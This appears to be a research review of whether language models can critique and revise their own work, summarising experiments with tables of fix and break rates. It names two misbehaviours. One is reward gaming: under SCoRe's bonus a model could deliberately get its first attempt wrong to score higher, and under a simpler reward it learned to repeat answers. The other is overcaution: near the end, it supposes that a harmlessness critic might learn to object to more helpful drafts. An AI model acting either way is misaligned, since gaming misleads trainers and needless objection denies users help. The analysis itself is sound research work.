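Even the best method missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors, and more than two thirds of the problems it reported were not among them. Some of those may have been real faults, but if most were wrong, a model revising the document to address them would do a lot of damage.

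Khullar and colleagues' experiments provide stronger evidence for reviewing in a new conversation, because their models distinguished good code from bad much better that way. A new conversation also uses fewer tokens. Song estimates that a review takes about 5,000 tokens, while the conversation that produced the document may exceed 50,000. The developer still has to copy over any source or requirement that the critic needs to check the draft.

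### Stronger critics and their cost

A stronger critic should help with errors that the writer can't recognize in any conversation. In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues tested the Llama 2 and Qwen 2 families and found that filtering a writer's answers with a stronger critic improves them more, but the benefit shrinks as the writer becomes stronger.

These results only support using stronger critics as filters, which don't have to explain what is wrong. The experiment also didn't isolate the benefit of using a different model of equal ability as the critic.

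The strongest checker may not be the best use of limited computation. A model with 72 billion parameters needs roughly ten times as much computation per token as one with 7 billion, so with the same computation a developer could collect several judgements from the smaller model or sample more answers. Song and colleagues suggest searching for the most efficient pairing of model and checker, but warn that this might require very many experiments. Using a smaller model to check a larger one takes less computation, but they found that it doesn't always improve the answers.

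A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use as a critic. It can have the model critique drafts in a new conversation, use another company's model of similar ability, train a critic, or spend more computation on each critique. A company training a smaller model can also use a stronger model as the critic. If it can afford a much stronger one for every draft, it should also test whether having that model write the answers gives better training data.

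### Errors that critics share

A second critic helps less when it misses the same errors as the first. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of errors that two critics miss, and r the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose a model gets 20 answers wrong and each of two critics misses 10 of them. If their misses are unrelated, they miss 5 of the same errors on average. But if 8 of the errors come from a misconception that both critics share, so that both miss them, and each critic misses 2 of the other 12 at random, they miss 8.3 of the same errors on average. The second critic then catches an average of fewer than 2 of the 10 errors the first one missed, instead of 5.

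Models from different companies can share misconceptions because they learn from many of the same websites and books, and sometimes from text that other models wrote. If a false claim appears much more often than its correction, a critic from another company may accept it too, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the claim is true. Before relying on a second model, a developer can test both models on a set of known errors and count how many they both miss.

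The extreme case is a new conversation with the same model, where the critic has exactly the same knowledge as the writer. Song used new conversations to review the paper on cross-context review itself. One review found 15 errors but missed that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Another review, focused on the references, caught them. Changing what the critic looks for can therefore expose some errors without changing the model, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

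### Training with a separate critic

Song and colleagues also tested what happens when a stronger model selects the training data. They repeatedly trained Qwen 1.5 7B on its own GSM8K solutions, using the fixed 72-billion-parameter version to decide which ones to keep. The share of questions the model could solve at least once in many attempts fell over successive rounds, as in ordinary self-improvement, but it didn't fall when the researchers used the correct answers as the filter. On some questions, the small model had settled on wrong answers that the larger one accepted.

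A stronger judge can therefore still pass on its mistakes through training. This experiment involved filtering, so it doesn't show whether a separate critic's feedback leads to better revisions for training. Tsui's fine-tuning experiment doesn't show this either, because it used existing examples of reasoning, and Song didn't train a model. Better error detection makes such an improvement plausible.

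In the earlier example, following a self-critic that was right 60% of the time gained less than direct revision, which uses no critique. With the same gains and losses, a separate critic would have to be right more than two thirds of the time to beat direct revision. One that was right 80% of the time would gain 7 points on average, 2 more than direct revision.

To find out whether that advantage survives training, a developer could have one model revise the same drafts in three ways: with its own critiques, with a separate critic's, and with none. The developer could then train three copies of a model, one on each set of revisions, and compare them to see what the separate critic added. Each method should get the same computing budget, so that methods that need less computing per revision can generate more revisions or choose among several.

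## Can training make self-critique reliable?

A developer can try to train a model to write better critiques, but this requires labels, and labels from the model itself can reinforce its errors. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that 3 is the only solution of x² = 9. It gives that answer and judges it correct in its critique. Training on that judgment makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

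Methods that make self-critique more reliable use outside information during training, even when their names suggest that the model improves by itself. This information may be a known final answer, a worked solution, a stronger model's critiques or human ratings. After training, the model corrects its answers without this information.

### Why copying corrections fails

The obvious approach is to collect successful corrections and fine-tune the model to reproduce them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. After the model attempted each problem from MATH, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any. The model revised its solution directly, without writing a critique.

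The researchers used the known answers to build two kinds of training set. One kept only cases where the second attempt corrected the first. The other paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding examples where both attempts were right. The table also includes their own method, SCoRe. The fix and break rates are calculated from their results on 500 test problems.

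| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same pairs and unchanged right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
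| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

A model trained only on corrections has no examples of when to leave an answer alone. But adding such examples to the training pairs made the model stop correcting anything, which Kumar and colleagues call "behaviour collapse".

Fine-tuning also changes the mistakes a model makes, so the model may be practising on errors it no longer makes. As training on the pairs continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model but worse at correcting its own new ones. In code, training on pairs likewise raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing programs written by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

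### How SCoRe avoids trivial edits

Reinforcement learning can keep up with a model's mistakes as they change during training, because the model practises correcting attempts it has just written. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct second attempts, both attempts improved together and the model learned to repeat its first answer. On the training problems, giving the best possible answer first and repeating it gets as much reward as learning to correct mistakes.

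SCoRe has two stages to prevent this. The first rewards right second attempts while a strong penalty keeps the first attempts close to the original model's. The first attempts therefore stay about as flawed as before, and the model can earn more only by changing them. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, correcting an error adds 2 points to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and repeating an answer adds nothing.

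With that value, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3 points in total, while two right attempts earn 2. The model could therefore score higher by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose. It doesn't seem to have done so on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points.

In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 · 6 · 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and incorrectly gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, multiplied to get 24, and correctly gave the remainder as 3.

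Kumar and colleagues report that their training method, SCoRe, improved self-correction by 15.6 points, but most of this gain came from the model changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the trained model's by 4.4. The share of all problems that revision fixed rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, while the share it changed from correct to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. After its second attempt, the SCoRe model was only 2.6 points more accurate than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, which reached 61.8% in one attempt.

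Both stages of training contributed to the gain from revision, which fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. The gain was larger on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent answers added 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for revisions and then voting added 10.5. The researchers trained only one round of revision, so further rounds may help less.

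### Keeping right answers and changing wrong ones

In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang and colleagues also found the trade-off between fixing errors and keeping right answers when they put worked examples in the prompt. Examples of correcting a wrong answer led models to fix more errors but also to spoil more right answers. Examples of keeping a right answer reduced both.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on similar examples, made automatically from ordinary questions with known answers. The table shows the results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

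| Training examples | First answer | After revision | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 63.6% | 63.8% | 42.8% | 24.2% |
| Keeping right answers | 53.8% | 53.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Changing wrong answers | 58.8% | 41.5% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Both | 62.4% | 74.0% | 57.8% | 16.3% |

The model trained only on wrong answers learned to reverse nearly all its answers. Training on a mixture of wrong and right answers improved both rates at once, so training can overcome the trade-off. In the best mixture on BoolQ, the answer was already right in about 40% of examples.

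On GSM8K, the mixture raised accuracy after revision from 40.3% to 44.2%, but first answers were 3.3 points less accurate than with ordinary fine-tuning. Adding ordinary examples largely fixed this. It is less clear how widely the method works, since Gemini stopped revising at all after training on a similar mixture in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

### Critiques written with the solution in view

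Neither of these methods trains a model to say what is wrong. Known answers show whether a solution is wrong, but not where the error is. To address this, *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study with members of Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces SCRIT, a method that lets the critic see a correct solution while it writes its training examples.

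Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct first analysed a correct solution, then checked another solution step by step until it found an error. It gave a verdict and wrote a corrected solution. The model often approved wrong steps when it had no correct solution for comparison. Even with one, it could approve every step and then reject the final answer only because it didn't match the correct solution's.

To remove such critiques, the researchers had the same model judge each corrected solution, this time without the reference, and kept only critiques whose corrections it accepted. The filter kept 51.4% of 665,000 critiques, ranging from 91.8% on GSM8K problems to 27.1% on olympiad problems. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 170,000 of the accepted critiques, without the reference solutions. Because the filter never compares the correction with the known answer, it can still pass an error that the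 model doesn't recognize.

The trained model corrected 50.0% of deliberately chosen wrong solutions, up from 39.7%. On an even mixture of right and wrong solutions, its final accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.1%. But on its own solutions, the case that matters for self-critique, its average accuracy over eight tests rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. Most of that gain came from one science test, where accuracy rose 7.9 points, while the average gain on the other seven was about 0.2 points.

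Averaged over the three sets of solutions, accuracy was 53.0% before training, 55.1% after training on critiques written without a reference solution, and 58.3% after training with SCRIT. Training therefore helped even without outside information, but the comparison suggests that the reference solutions accounted for more than half of SCRIT's gain.

### Rewarding a critique for its correction

Critiques can also be judged by what the model does with them. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, have a model solve a problem, write several critiques of its solution, and write several corrections after each one. If m of the n corrections that follow a critique are right, the critique earns

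reward = m/n + h

where h is −1 if a set of rules detects something made up in the critique, and 0 otherwise. A critique followed by six right corrections out of eight earns 0.75, or −0.25 if it contains an invention. Right first solutions and right corrections earn their own rewards.

The SCOP method depends on more than known answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, wrote the first critiques and corrections for training with access to correct solutions. The reinforcement learning then used fresh solutions throughout, because critics trained in rounds had fallen behind the models they criticized. A third-round critic scored 27.8% on solutions from the second-round model but 20.1% on those from the third-round model. Harder errors may explain part of the drop, since critics from earlier rounds also did worst on the third-round solutions.

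With SCOP, revision raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 71.3% to 76.6%. It fixed 41% of wrong answers and turned 9% of right ones wrong. However, fine-tuning on pairs gave better first answers, at 73.9%, so SCOP finished only 2.7 points above the best single-answer score. SCOP's final score in this comparison is two points lower than in the paper's main results for MATH, although the other methods' scores are the same in both.

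Rewarding a critic for successful corrections doesn't necessarily teach it to recognize errors. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), including researchers from Fudan University and ByteDance, trained one copy of a small model as a critic while another, fixed copy wrote the answers and revisions. When they rewarded the critic for correct revisions, it became too cautious and let errors stand. When they gave most of the reward for fixing wrong answers, it became too aggressive, and the revisions made more correct answers wrong. Each reward improved the critic's judgment of either correct or incorrect answers but worsened its judgment of the other kind.

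Critique-RL therefore first trains the critic to judge whether an answer is correct, using the known answer to decide the reward. The second stage rewards the critic when the revised answer is correct, but keeps a smaller reward for correct judgements and penalizes the critic for moving far from its first-stage behaviour. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. In the last column, an oracle decided which answers needed revision.

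| Test | No critic | Fine-tuned critic | Critique-RL | Critique-RL with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 90.4% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% | 78.3% |

On MATH, the share of correct verdicts rose from 67.6% for the fine-tuned critic to 85.2%. On AQuA it reached only 78.1%, and wrong verdicts there lowered the result by more than 12 points (last column). A smaller model did better by answering, criticizing and revising than by using the same number of calls to vote among independent answers, so the gain didn't come only from extra attempts.

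### Imitating a better-informed critic

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, also show the critic a reference solution, but use it differently from SCRIT. They don't fine-tune on finished critiques. The critic in training writes a critique without the solution, and a copy that can see the solution shows, at each point in the text, which words it would have found likely. Training moves the critic's probabilities towards the copy's. Write V for the critic in training, V* for the copy, x for the problem, y for the attempt and s for the solution. Training minimizes

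D(V(· | x, y), V*(· | x, y, s)) + λL

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, L penalizes wrong verdicts, and λ sets its weight.

The critic gets feedback on text it wrote itself, which avoids the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found. When Wu and Raghunathan instead fine-tuned a critic on the informed copy's finished critiques, the critic did not improve.

Qwen3-8B attempted hard mathematics and science problems, with up to 20 rounds of critique and revision. Problems counted as "hard" if the model had solved them in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts, and as "hardest" if it had never solved them.

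| Method | Maths, hard | Maths, hardest | Science, hard | Science, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with its trained critic | 27.4% | 5.5% | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, no critic | 17.8% | 2.7% | 25.1% | 8.9% |

On the hard mathematics problems, the untrained critic reached 20.6%, and training raised that by about a third. On the hardest science problems, the untrained critic reached only 2.1%. The model could already solve almost none of the problems in these sets, so they are a poor test of how often the critic would spoil correct answers from a model that is usually right.

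Part of the gain came from the content of the critiques. To measure this, the researchers used the known answers for every verdict and changed only the written feedback. On the hard mathematics problems, the untrained model's feedback added 5.2 points compared with a bare statement that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained critic's feedback added another 3.2 points.

Human ratings are another way to train on the content of critiques. According to Wu and Raghunathan, DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) used them to train a meta-verifier, a model that grades the verifier's feedback, and then trained the verifier with the meta-verifier's grades. Wu and Raghunathan saw little effect from a similar method, but they used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so their result doesn't test DeepSeek's method.

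### Revision inside a model's reasoning

Reasoning models revise before they give an answer. As Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *MM-ReCoder*, self-checking emerged in DeepSeek-R1 during reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. This training uses the same outside information as SCoRe, but nobody has to mark where one attempt ends and the next begins.

Phrases such as "let me check" in a model's reasoning don't show whether the check corrected anything. To find out, researchers would have to compare the first complete answer in the reasoning with the final one and calculate how often wrong answers become right and right answers become wrong, as for any other revision. If nearly all checks confirm the first answer, they make the reasoning longer without improving accuracy.

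*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. It compares models trained only to solve problems with models trained only to judge their own solutions. Accuracy was similar on six benchmarks, but the models trained to judge produced much shorter reasoning. The paper's explanation is that they were better at recognizing when a solution was likely to be wrong and needed checking. The similar accuracy suggests that some of the longer reasoning was unnecessary, though length alone doesn't show that the unnecessary part was repeated checking.

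Training a model to answer correctly doesn't automatically teach it to revise its answers. When Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini only on its first attempts, a second attempt lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. Wu and Raghunathan trained Qwen3-8B on known answers until it stopped improving, and it became only slightly better at checking its solutions. With the same amount of computation, the original model did better by revising its answers than by sampling new ones, but the trained model did better by sampling.

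These results are consistent with Tsui's finding that reasoning models readily correct planted errors, because those errors haven't already passed the models' own checks.

Wu and Raghunathan then continued training the same model with critiques and revisions included, rewarding it when the final answer was right. The accuracy of its first answers, before any critique, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard mathematics and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems. The same amount of further ordinary training gave no improvement.

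The critiques didn't have to be especially good for this to work. Across the two sets of problems combined, first-answer accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% when the trained critic supplied the feedback and to 29.8% when the model criticized itself without that training. The difference was larger after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with the trained critic and 39.4% with untrained self-critique. This suggests that noisy critiques can be useful in training, at least when known answers determine the reward.

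### From checkable answers to harm and style

Critique skills carry over between subjects with checkable answers. After training on mathematics alone, SCRIT's accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong science solutions rose from 52.8% to 61.4%. Training on science critiques raised it to 67.4%, so mathematics training gave a little more than half of that gain. Careful checking seems to transfer more easily than subject knowledge. Xi and colleagues' critic, trained on three mathematics datasets, added 9.4 points on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, but only 2 on TheoremQA, which requires knowledge of particular theorems.

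Reliable self-critique of harmlessness and style is further off, because neither has an answer key. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether their method extends to open-ended tasks. The closest evidence comes from MM-ReCoder, a model that writes code to reproduce a picture of a chart, then revises the code after viewing the result. A program can check whether the code runs and whether the chart has the right labels, but not whether it looks good. The automatic rules gave full marks to one chart with overlapping text, so Tang, Zhang and colleagues added a score from a vision model with 72 billion parameters.

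Before such training, revision mostly repaired code that wouldn't run. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average score by 1.5 points but lowered scores by about 1 point on charts that had already rendered. MM-ReCoder improved such charts too. A model can therefore learn to revise a chart's appearance, but MM-ReCoder learned partly from another model's judgements and could pick up that model's preferences.

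A critic trained on mathematics might also check each part of a reply and leave sound parts alone when it judges harmlessness, but that training would not teach it which doses are dangerous. A developer could show the critic a reply that people had approved, as SCRIT does with solutions, but two good replies to a medical question can differ much more than two right answers to an equation. If the approved reply is very cautious, the critic may learn to object to any draft that gives more help. Having people rate the critiques would avoid that problem, but it would require the labelling that self-critique was supposed to replace.

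A direct test would be to train a critic only on mathematics, then have it judge replies that people have labelled harmful or harmless. If training makes it flag more of the harmful replies but no more of the harmless ones, the skill has carried over. If it flags more of both, it may only have learned to object more often.
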